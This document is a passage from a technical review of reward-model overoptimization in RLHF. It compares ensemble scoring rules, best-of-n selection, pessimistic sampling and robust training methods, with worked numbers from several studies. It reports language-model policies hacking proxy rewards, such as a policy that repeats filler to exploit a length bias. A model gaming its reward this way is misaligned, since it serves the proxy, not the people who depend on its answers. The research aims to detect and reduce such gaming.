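| 0.1 | 5 | −0.14 | −11.40 |

At β = 1, UWO scores B too high because it doesn't account for the skew in B's scores. Adding the next term overcorrects and lowers the score to 0.43, which is further from the exact value than UWO's score.

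At small β, UWO becomes too harsh. Once λ exceeds 1.17, B's UWO score is below −0.3, the lowest score any member gave it. UWO in effect treats the scores as normally distributed, and a normal distribution has no lower limit, so the adversary can push the average down indefinitely as the KL penalty shrinks. With the five actual scores, the adversary can't push the average below the lowest one. UWO can also fall below the minimum at ordinary values of λ. At λ = 0.5, this happens when one model scores a response more than 10 units below four models that agree, or more than 2.5 units above them. UWO is therefore not always milder than WCO. Response D, for example, has a WCO score of 2.1 and a UWO score of 1.65.

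Hahami and colleagues object that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify a value below the lowest one. That is true if the five scores cover every possibility. If they are a sample of the many reward models that the same data could have produced, a sixth model might score the response lower, so the exact formula can give too high a value when applied to only five scores. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the correct effective reward at β = 0.25 is 2 below the mean, but the lowest of five scores is on average only 1.16 below it.

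### Estimating variance from five members

Five scores give a poor estimate of variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error for k members at √(2/(k − 1)), which assumes normally distributed rewards. The error is about 71% for five members. Reducing it to 25% would take 33 members, and 10% would take 201.

They divide the sum of squared deviations by k − 1, while Coste and colleagues divide by k, which gives a variance 20% lower for five members. B's variance is 3.6 by the first formula and 2.9 by the second, so UWO switches from B to A at λ = 0.30 with the first and at λ = 0.38 with the second.

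Selecting among many responses makes the estimation error more harmful. Under the same normal assumption, about 1 response in 200 has an estimated variance below 5% of its true variance. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 therefore includes about five responses that, by chance, receive less than 5% of the penalty they should, which makes UWO more likely to select them.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend UWO's truncated form over the exact formula for small ensembles, because the later terms of the series are even harder to estimate. But the exact formula does not require estimating those terms separately, and it never falls below the lowest score. It also never lowers a response's score when one member's reward rises, so it ranks D above A at every β.

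### Penalties that leave the curve unchanged

Even a perfectly measured penalty may have no effect on the gold-versus-KL curve. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a penalty that preserves the order doesn't change which response it picks at any n. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-n with an objective that also uses only the ranking of rewards, so such a penalty has no effect there either.

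If the members disagree equally about every response, UWO subtracts the same amount from every score and leaves the order unchanged. The order can also survive when disagreement varies. Suppose the variance rises linearly with the mean, as c + m · mean. The UWO score is then

UWO = (1 − λm) · mean − λc

The order stays the same as long as λm is less than 1. At λm = 1 every response has the same score, and beyond that the order reverses.

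A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the spacing of the scores. Because the optimal policy weights each response by exp(score/β), adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and multiplying every score by a positive number s has the same effect as dividing β by s. Rescaling the scores therefore changes the policy at a given β, but not the set of policies produced as β varies, so the gold-versus-KL curve stays the same. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this for a broad family of divergences and allows the added constant to differ between prompts. The multiplier must be the same for every prompt, or it changes how the policy divides its KL divergence among prompts.

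With λ = 0.5 and m = 0.8, for example, the penalty shrinks score differences to 60% of their original size. Training against UWO at β = 0.06 then gives the same optimal policy as training against the mean at β = 0.1. If both rules use β = 0.06, UWO may show less overoptimization, but only because its penalty has the same effect as a larger β.

These results describe exact optima, which training may not reach. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reports that PPO and GRPO gained much less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n came close to it. A rescaled reward can therefore change how a PPO run proceeds even if the set of optimal policies stays the same. In standard GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the rescaling, so a linear penalty with λm below 1 leaves every advantage unchanged.

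### Changing the order or the spacing

Changing the gaps between scores can raise a KL-regularized policy's peak gold reward, even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and gold rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Its average gold reward is 0.33, and optimizing against these scores only lowers it. If a penalty reduces the top score from 2 to 1.1, the optimal policy's average gold reward instead rises as β decreases, peaking at 0.42 when β is about 0.5, and then falls. Best-of-n doesn't improve, because the ranking is unchanged and it therefore picks the same responses as before.

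A new derivation from the closed-form optimum shows when a small UWO penalty raises the peak. Increasing λ by a small amount δ multiplies the weight of each response by exp(−δ · variance/β), which reduces the weight most where the members disagree most. At a fixed β, starting from mean aggregation, the average gold reward therefore changes at the rate −Cov(gold, variance)/β. At the peak, a small change in β has no first-order effect on gold reward, so the height of the peak changes at the same rate:

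d(peak height)/dλ = −Cov(gold, variance)/β

The covariance is taken over the responses that the policy at the peak gives to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. A small penalty raises the peak if responses with more disagreement have lower gold rewards, and lowers it if they have higher ones. A penalty linear in the mean score has no effect, because gold reward and mean score are uncorrelated at the peak. If they were correlated, changing β would still improve the policy.

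An experimenter can also compare the rules without training a policy. *Theoretical Limits* proves that the optimal policy's gain in gold reward is a covariance over the reference policy's responses:

gain = Cov( gold, exp(score/β)/E[exp(score/β)] )

The same sampled responses can therefore give the optimal gold-versus-KL curves for the mean, WCO and UWO. In tests on safety and summarization, the estimate of the reward gain typically converged with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. It converges more slowly at small β, where overoptimization is most likely.

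Yu and colleagues found a penalty that raises the peak for best-of-n without using an ensemble. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then penalized new responses in proportion to the network's squared error. They tested the penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with answer correctness as the true reward. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512; with the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. Best-of-n depends only on how the responses are ranked, so the penalty must have changed the ranking.

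When the penalty used features from a random network instead of the reward model, it improved the final accuracy but not the peak. In a separate comparison without a penalty, accuracy peaked at 78.9% and ended at 71.2%. The random-network penalty, with a weight of 0.8, raised the final accuracy to 74.9%, but the peak was 78.1%, no higher than without a penalty. At the same weight, the penalty based on the reward model's features raised the final accuracy to 81.0% and the peak to 82.1%.

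## Best-of-n sampling against an ensemble

Best-of-n sampling is the cleanest test of a scoring rule because the rule cannot change how fast the policy moves. Every rule ranks the same n candidates, and by the usual formula the KL divergence depends only on n. No learning rate, KL penalty or training run can favour one rule over another. A conservative rule can therefore move the peak to a larger n only by choosing different responses. If the new peak is no higher, the rule must have chosen worse responses than the original rule at small n.

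### The 2023 experiment

Coste and colleagues used the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, as the policy. They made proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion, respectively. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for RLHF research.

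Coste and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on 10,000 demonstrations of following instructions. The fine-tuned policy then wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. They also made a 'noisy' version of the data by flipping 25% of the labels, which is about how often human annotators disagree. They trained each proxy for five passes over the comparisons, and the proxies reached 60–75% accuracy on unseen comparisons.

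The five members of an ensemble were trained on the same data, including the same flipped labels. Their random seeds changed only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues did not split the data among the members, because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

Coste and colleagues found that with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and correct labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model. With flipped labels the gain was about 75%, although the paper's abstract gives 70%. Under worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO), gold reward did not start to fall at any n up to 12,500, with or without flipped labels. Under mean aggregation it fell only when labels were flipped. The ensembles kept their advantage when the researchers flipped 35% of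 the labels.

The mean's downturn is the best evidence in this experiment that pessimism has an effect beyond that of averaging. The win rates at n = 12,500 barely differ. With flipped labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, WCO won 58.3% of comparisons against single models, compared with 57.8% for the mean and 58.2% for UWO.

A win rate doesn't measure how badly a response loses, so a few severe failures could lower the average gold reward without changing the win rate much. If a rule picks a response 5 standard deviations worse on 2% of prompts, its average gold reward falls by 0.1 standard deviations, but its win rate falls by little more than 1 point. WCO should prevent such failures when at least one ensemble member gives the bad response a low reward.

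The percentages also make the gains look larger than the win rates do. A percentage gain depends on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If differences in gold reward between paired responses are roughly normal, a 58% win rate means an average lead of only about 0.2 standard deviations of those differences.

The earlier breakdown of win rates showed that averaging supplies most of the best-of-n gain at every proxy size. This is likely in part because the candidates come from the same kind of model that wrote the training comparisons. Few of them differ much from the proxies' training data, so a penalty on disagreement has little effect. Coste and colleagues also found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. UWO with λ = 0 is the mean, so λ should matter little if most of the gain comes from averaging.

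The single models behaved differently under optimization even though their validation losses were similar. The 44-million-parameter model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer therefore can't use validation loss to identify a robust model, and an ensemble protects against picking a bad one. Part of the reported gain comes from this protection, because the baseline is the average of the five single models. A developer who could measure gold reward might choose the best model and gain less from the ensemble.

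Performance improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but in most cases hardly changed with a fifth. If each member's noise were independent and had the same variance as the gold reward, the correlation between the ensemble's mean reward and the gold reward would rise smoothly, from 0.87 with three members to 0.89 with four and 0.91 with five. The jump at four members may therefore reflect which model was added as well as the size of the ensemble.

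The responses show an error that none of the rules removed. On a prompt asking for the closest airport to Seattle, the single model's choice went on to describe a direct flight from San Francisco. The three ensemble rules selected answers that named the right airport but put it 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away. At least two of these distances must be wrong, and WCO's choice also gave the wrong airport code.

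The WCO and UWO curves are cut off at n = 12,500, too early to show where they peak, but each peak is at least as high as the last point on its curve. So if a conservative rule's curve ends above the highest point of the mean's curve, the rule has raised the peak.

### An audit with five different judges

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared scoring rules on GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong. Their five reward models were more varied than those of 2023. Three were versions of a DeBERTa reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one used Gemma-2B and one used Mistral-7B. SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, generated up to 32 candidate answers for each of 320 problems. Afrin and Shihab used 120 problems to fit the rules, 80 to estimate error bounds and the remaining 120 to test.

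The six rules tested were the best single judge, the mean, the minimum, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and two that try to correct for related errors, covariance weighting and CARE. Covariance weighting weights the judges to minimize the variance of their combined error. CARE estimates hidden factors that influence several judges at once.

| Rule, with five judges and 32 candidates | Problems solved out of 120 |
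|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

No rule was reliably better or worse than the mean. The conservative rules solved one more problem than the mean's 12, with a 95% interval for the difference from two fewer to five more. Five more would be a gain of about 40%, so the result does not rule out a useful benefit from pessimism. The comparison is too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one in the 2023 win rates.

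The rules differed more in how much they inflated the chosen answer's score. Afrin and Shihab measured inflation as how far the score exceeded true quality, after removing offsets shared by all answers to a prompt. The best single judge inflated the score by 0.104 more than the mean did (interval 0.067 to 0.144). Only covariance weighting did no worse than the mean. The minimum therefore had no advantage here, even though it gives lower scores overall. This fits the earlier calculation that taking the minimum removes less noise than averaging when errors are independent.

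The benefit of using several judges was clearer. Compared with using the average single judge, selecting answers with the five-judge panel raised the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced score inflation by 0.107. To compare panel sizes, Afrin and Shihab averaged over every possible panel of each size, so the result does not depend on which judges they added first.

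The audit covers one task and one weak generator, which solves only about 3% of the items. Only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct candidate, so every rule had to fail on the other 76. The search was also short, with 32 candidates, or about 2.5 nats, compared with 8.4 nats in the 2023 experiment. The audit therefore could not have detected an advantage that appears only under heavy optimization.

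Afrin and Shihab also describe a related audit by Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, which tested how well a single judge chose among four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The judge was much worse at choosing a response than its overall correlation with quality suggested. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, but best-of-n depends only on the ranking within each prompt.

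### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

Suppose a proxy ranks responses correctly except for 1 in 1,000, which is of average quality but gets the highest score. The chance that n candidates include at least one of these exceptions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% at n = 10, 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. If quality is normally distributed, the best ordinary candidate improves slowly over the same range, from 1.5 standard deviations above average to 3.2. The expected gold reward therefore peaks at about 2.3 near n = 130 and falls to 1.2 by n = 1,000.

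Suppose the mean of five members has this flaw, but only 1 response in 10,000 gets too high a score from all five. WCO fails only on those responses. If it ranks ordinary responses as well as the mean does, its pessimism makes the peak both later, at about n = 900, and higher, at 2.9.

The height of WCO's peak depends on how much accuracy WCO gives up on ordinary responses. If its scores had a correlation of only 0.78 with their gold rewards, its peak would still be near n = 900 but would be no higher than 2.3, so pessimism would only have delayed the peak. With the correlations calculated earlier for independent noise, 0.91 for the mean and 0.83 for WCO, the peaks are 2.1 and 2.4, so WCO's is still higher. These numbers depend on how rarely a response fools every ensemble member.

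Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general bound for a single prompt. Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Compare best-of-n with some better policy, and let C be the average, over that policy's responses, of how many times likelier it is than the reference to produce each one. C is small when the reference already produces good responses fairly often. Once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in gold reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

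R · C · ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n

The term divided by n shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The √n term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference. The mean squared error on the chosen responses can therefore be as large as nε², which allows an average error of up to ε√n. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the √n term is 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it reaches 1, which is the full range of the rewards, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

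Averaging improves this bound by lowering ε. If five members make errors that are independent, equal in size and zero on average, ε falls by a factor of √5. If we ignore the logarithm, the best n in the bound rises by a factor of 1.7 and the guaranteed shortfall drops by 42%.

Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-n cannot reduce the shortfall below roughly ε^(2/3), however well n is chosen. The best possible method can reduce it to an amount proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these limits are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and C. Best-of-n can match the better rate when there is a modest cap on how many times likelier the comparison policy makes any single response, but they expect that cap to be much larger than C in general.

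### A pessimistic selection rule

To reach the better rate, Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It uses one reward model and treats rarity, not disagreement, as the source of uncertainty. The rule aims to maximize expected proxy reward minus a coefficient η times the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared value of π/π₀ − 1 over the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues call the coefficient β, but here that letter stands for the KL penalty. The optimal policy is

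π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max( 0, (r(x, y) − t)/η )

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below t get no probability. Above t, the multiplier rises in a straight line with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

The algorithm draws n responses to estimate t, then draws a second batch. It goes through the second batch in order, accepts each response with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra response from the reference policy.

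Suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η = 0.02. The threshold is then 0.8 and the largest multiplier is 10. In the earlier example, where 1 response in 1,000 is flawed but scores at the top, this rule returns a flawed response about 1% of the time once n is large. Best-of-n does so 63% of the time at n = 1,000.

A well-chosen n would have done almost as well as the pessimistic rule. The rule's average choice is at the 93rd percentile of proxy reward, the same as best-of-14, which returns a flawed response 1.4% of the time. The rule's main benefit in this example is that a needlessly large n does no harm.

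The formal guarantee has the same character. Once n exceeds an amount roughly proportional to R/η, the shortfall is, up to a constant factor, at most

√C · ε + ηC + ε²/η

and stays below this limit however large n becomes. Setting η = ε/√C makes the three parts equal and matches the best possible rate. The developer would need to know C and ε to choose that value. Gold reward can still fall as n grows if it started out better than the guarantee, but it cannot fall below the guaranteed level. According to Huang and colleagues, the optimum under a KL penalty can miss the best rate at every β.

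In tests on GSM8K with several language models and a single reward model, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy under the pessimistic rule did not fall. The pessimistic rule also outscored best-of-n in several tests without tuning n. This is evidence that the rule is robust to a bad choice of n, which is a weaker result than a higher peak accuracy. The penalty that Yu, Wu and Block tested on the same benchmark did raise the peak.

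### Choosing the number of candidates

A developer who has some gold scores can also look for the peak directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduced a method called HedgeTune for this. It first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so the expected gold reward stops changing with n where

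∫ gold(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation for n and rounds the answer. It needs both proxy and gold scores for a sample of responses, but only once. A stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use could supply the gold scores.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the curve has at most one turning point is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded, non-negative gold reward. One counterexample is a gold reward of 1 between the 50th and 99th proxy percentiles and in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. The expected gold reward then rises to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to about 0.05 at n = 450 and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 10,000. The curve has a single peak if the gold reward rises once and then falls once as the proxy percentile increases. Otherwise, a solution to the equation might be a low point or the smaller of two peaks, so a developer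 should check it against the whole curve.

Soft best-of-n weakens the selection without changing n. It picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/T). A very small T gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large T gives a uniformly random choice. If n is already too large, raising T can recover much of the lost gold reward.

In one synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the gold reward except on the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. When this top group contained 5% of the responses, soft best-of-n with the best T gained about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. This compares the two methods at the same n, so it does not show that soft best-of-n improves on ordinary best-of-n at the best n for the ordinary method.

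They also proposed drawing the number of candidates at random, as 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number, and returning the candidate with the highest score. When the reward is the proxy percentile, this method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could achieve the same expected proxy reward. A developer can therefore estimate the gold-versus-KL curve of an ideal KL-penalized policy for that reward without training one.

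Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on trained proxies using data from the 2023 ensemble experiment, which contains 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all with gold scores. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped, and used four random seeds for each setting. They then scored the responses to 800 prompts.

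Where gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, tuning n was enough to find the peak, and soft best-of-n with a tuned T reached the same level without the later decline. Some proxies conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and for these the reference policy was the best choice.

These tests used single proxies, for which tuning finds the existing peak but does not raise it. With the same data, an experimenter could test ensembles directly by tuning n separately for a single model, the mean, WCO and UWO on some of the prompts, then comparing their gold rewards on the rest. Each rule would have its own best stopping point, up to the same limit of about 8.4 nats.

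## PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty

Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, so it makes any response at most n times as likely. If the reference writes a response once in a billion attempts, best-of-12,500 returns it at most once in 80,000. PPO and GRPO have no such cap. They reinforce whatever the current policy does that scores well, such as writing another sentence, and then sample from the updated policy. After thousands of updates, the policy may routinely write responses that the reference would almost never produce.

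Training also moves the policy much further from the reference than best-of-n does. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that PPO reached its highest gold reward at a KL divergence of 27 nats. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need almost 2 trillion candidates per prompt to reach that distance. The change per token is still modest, at 0.21 nats over 128 tokens, the maximum response length in their setup. At that rate, the trained policy's tokens are about 24% more probable, on a geometric average, than under the reference.

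### How the scoring rule changes the pace

With best-of-n, every scoring rule travels the same distance at a given n. In training, the scoring rule also affects how far the policy has moved after a given number of steps. An idealized model shows why. Suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(η · score), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t updates the policy is

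π_t(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( ηt · score(x, y) )

This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηt). In this model, training without a penalty passes through the same policies as lowering β step by step, and nothing makes it stop at the peak.

If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the distance after t updates is

KL = (ηts)²/2

The KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues observed in their runs without a penalty. If a disagreement penalty shrinks s from 1 to 0.8, the KL divergence after the same number of steps falls to 64% of its old value, so a UWO run reaches 16 nats when a mean run reaches 25. Even if both runs follow the same gold-versus-KL curve, with a peak at 16 nats, the UWO run ends at the peak and the mean run ends past it.

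GRPO largely removes this difference in pace. It divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so s drops out and the distance in the model is (ηt)²/2 under every scoring rule. PPO shares this property only if the implementation also standardizes its advantages. But standardizing also means that a very small disagreement penalty can determine the whole update when a group's mean scores are nearly equal. For example, if a group contains just two responses, with the same mean score and variances that differ by 0.1, UWO with λ = 0.5 separates them by only 0.05, but GRPO turns any gap between two responses into advantages of +1 and −1.

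Real training differs from this model because clipping limits each update, a single network handles every prompt, and the policy learns only from responses it has sampled.

### Less decline in the 2023 runs

Coste and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty against single reward models and against the ensemble's mean, WCO and UWO. The gold rewards for WCO and UWO, the two conservative rules, ended higher and fell less than the others, but they still fell, which they did not do in best-of-n. The single-model curve averages five runs, one against each member of the ensemble, while each of the other PPO curves comes from one random seed.

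Either a higher peak or a delay alone could produce this pattern. Coste and colleagues compared the rules by final performance and did not report numerical peak heights. Their KL estimator also makes the peak locations unreliable.

Coste and colleagues' sample responses come from runs with a small KL penalty, so the unpenalized policies may have been worse. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Coste and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of their content. The conservative policies wrote better answers, but these still had flaws. UWO's policy placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, and its analogy for cloud computing described accessing data "quickly and easily" four times.

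Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement within the ensemble during PPO training. With 25% label noise, the variance among members rose to about 2.5 times its starting value under mean aggregation, but rose by only about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. With correct labels, the variance started much lower, then almost tripled under the mean and rose only slightly under UWO.

The UWO policy probably gave up little mean reward to achieve this. Call the starting variance v. At the end of training, the mean policy's variance is 2.5v and the UWO policy's is 1.2v, so with λ = 0.1 their penalties differ by 0.13v. If UWO training did at least as well on its own objective as the mean policy would have done, then

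mean reward lost ≤ λ · (2.5v − 1.2v) = 0.13v

The policy could therefore avoid most of the growth in disagreement while losing at most 0.13 reward units per unit of starting variance.

These measurements show that the variance penalty worked as intended, but they are weak evidence about gold reward. UWO trains the policy to keep variance low, so low variance, like high proxy reward, is a sign that optimization succeeded. The policy could have lowered it by writing better responses, by moving away from the reference more slowly, or by favouring responses that all five ensemble members overrate. The higher final gold reward under UWO makes better responses a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out slower movement from the reference.

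### Larger models and unfamiliar tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the same two conservative rules, UWO and WCO, with larger models. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and the gold model was based on Llama 3 8B. The proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters, and each ensemble had four members. Most of the baselines still overoptimized, including the ensembles under both rules. They list PPO with a KL penalty as a separate baseline, which suggests that the ensembles ran without one.

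Dai and colleagues traced the problem to tokens that would not have appeared in the reward model's training data. A response counts as unsupported if it contains at least one token that could not occur at that point under the distribution of training responses. The share of the policy's responses that were unsupported grew during training. The researchers paired the policy's responses with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same response higher. The two models agreed on 75.9% of supported pairs and 58.1% of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

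If the score differences were normally distributed around zero, these accuracies would correspond to correlations of about 0.73 and 0.25 between proxy and gold differences, which is a larger drop than the accuracies suggest. A policy that gains proxy reward by writing unsupported responses would then gain only about a third as much gold reward, for the same amount of optimization, as one that stays with supported responses. This estimate is rough because a trained policy's responses tend to score above the initial model's, which shifts the differences away from zero.

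Dai and colleagues' remedy, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), changes PPO's value function instead of the reward. A second output of the reward model predicts which tokens could have come from the training data. BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves other values unchanged. UWO, in contrast, lowers the score of any response that its reward models disagree about, including ordinary responses well within the training data. In their experiments, gold reward kept rising under BSPO at all three proxy reward model sizes and ended higher than under every baseline.

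### A later and lower peak

Wang and colleagues report the height and location of each method's peak, which makes their results more useful for distinguishing a delayed peak from a higher one. Their policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. The main proxy was a 184-million-parameter reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder, and the gold model used the larger DeBERTa-v3-large. They trained the proxy on 20,000 response pairs labelled by the gold model, and it then agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of held-out pairs.

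Each run lasted 300 updates without a KL penalty, and each update used 16 prompts with 16 responses per prompt. Wang and colleagues measured gold reward and KL divergence on 512 separate prompts after every fifth update, and averaged the main curves over five seeds. Gold reward in the table is the improvement over the initial policy.

| Method | Peak height | Peak location, in nats |
|---|---|---|
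| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, mean aggregation | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, UWO with λ = 1 | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Value-robust (DRO) | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Regret-robust (DRRO), hard version | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Regret-robust (DRRO), soft version | 1.43 | 32.5 |

InfoRM penalizes responses that have unusual encodings in an auxiliary network. The two robust methods allow for a limited error in the proxy reward and optimize for the worst case within that limit.

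UWO's peak came later than PPO's and was 17% lower, which is worse than a pure delay. UWO's peak fell even further below GRPO's and came slightly earlier. The choice of comparison matters because Wang and colleagues do not state whether the ensembles ran on PPO or GRPO.

The heights of the peaks are more informative than their locations, mainly because the curves are nearly flat around the peaks. If PPO's curve follows the reinforcement-learning form of Gao and colleagues and peaks at 27.2 nats with a height of 1.20, it is still at 1.19 at 36.2 nats. Small fluctuations in measured gold reward could therefore move the recorded peak by several nats, but they could not easily account for a gap in height of 0.20. Sampling error in the KL estimate is a smaller problem. The estimate is the plain average of ln(p/q) over whole responses, and if ln(p/q) is normally distributed, sampling 512 prompts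 gives a standard error of only about 0.3 nats at 27 nats.

Pessimism does not explain most of the ensembles' deficit, because mean aggregation already peaked 0.26 below PPO and 0.33 below GRPO. Compared with mean aggregation, UWO raised the peak by 0.06 (6%) and moved it from 33.3 to 36.2 nats, which suggests a small reduction in overoptimization. Wang and colleagues do not give a numerical spread across seeds for these peaks, so the 0.06 difference may be noise.

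The deficit probably comes from the members' lower quality. Wang and colleagues built them from five small encoders: MiniLM, BERT-small, ELECTRA-small, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Each was trained for one pass over the gold-labelled pairs. PPO and GRPO instead used the DeBERTa proxy, which was already a working reward model before it was trained on those pairs and shared its architecture family with the gold model. The paper does not report the accuracy of individual members, but the shape of the curves fits this explanation. Under the same reinforcement-learning form, UWO's coefficients a and b are both about a quarter below PPO's, so its whole curve is roughly a quarter lower, as would happen with a noisier reward.

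Wang and colleagues standardized each ensemble member's scores with a running mean and standard deviation before combining them. This does not remove prompt-specific offsets, so some of the measured disagreement may not reflect uncertainty about a response.

They also implemented WCO, which they describe as an additional conservative check, but they report no results for it. They tried 20 settings of the soft regret-robust method and used the gold model to choose among them, but they mention no search over λ for UWO. UWO might have done better with similar tuning, and a developer without a gold model could not tune the soft regret-robust method this way.

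Wang and colleagues ran two further tests with different proxies. One used the original DeBERTa-v3-base reward model, before any training on gold labels, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. With this proxy, the methods' gold curves were further apart and overoptimization was more severe. The other used a DeBERTa-v3-large proxy, which agreed on 95.2% of pairs, and the curves of PPO, GRPO, the ensembles and the robust methods moved closer together. Wang and colleagues argue that an accurate proxy leaves little error for any robust method to correct. That is reasonable for the methods that use the proxy, but the ensembles, as described, do not include it as a member. Replacing it should therefore not change the ensembles' curves, and it is unclear why they would move closer to the others.

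The regret-robust method did best in a benchmark run by Wang and colleagues, who proposed it. BSPO had likewise done best in the earlier benchmark run by its proposers, Dai and colleagues, but in the later one its peak was 20% lower than plain PPO's. Different models and settings might explain the reversal, but it is a reason to wait for an independent test before accepting that the regret-robust method raises the peak.

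### Worst value and worst regret

The two robust methods used the same information about possible reward errors, but their peaks were 0.79 and 1.43. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) maximizes the lowest reward the policy could get under any plausible reward function. Distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO) minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the difference between the best policy's reward and the chosen policy's reward under the same reward function.

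Let rᵢ be the proxy reward of response i and πᵢ the probability that the policy gives it. Suppose the true rewards can differ from the proxy rewards by a total of at most δ, summed over all responses to the prompt. Then

worst value = Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ · max πᵢ

worst regret = δ + max(rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ

An adversary minimizes the policy's value by using the whole budget δ to lower the reward of the policy's most probable response. To maximize regret, it can instead use the budget to raise the reward of a response that the policy samples too rarely.

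Take three responses with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and let δ = 2.

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DRRO | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| DRO | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

DRO splits its probability equally between the top two responses because its penalty depends only on the largest probability, not on which response has it. More generally, there is always a DRO optimum that divides the probability equally among some number of top responses. DRRO keeps more weight on the response that the proxy ranks first, because moving more weight to the second would increase the regret if the first is at least as good as it seems.

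Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO earns at least as much gold reward as DRO whenever the proxy ranks all responses correctly. In that case, always picking the response with the highest proxy reward is already optimal, so there is no overoptimization for either method to prevent. In the example, if the gold rewards equal the proxy rewards, DRRO earns 2.75, DRO 2.50 and the highest-proxy-reward policy 3.00. If the first response's gold reward is only 1, which is within the budget, DRO earns 1.50, DRRO 1.25 and that policy 1.00.

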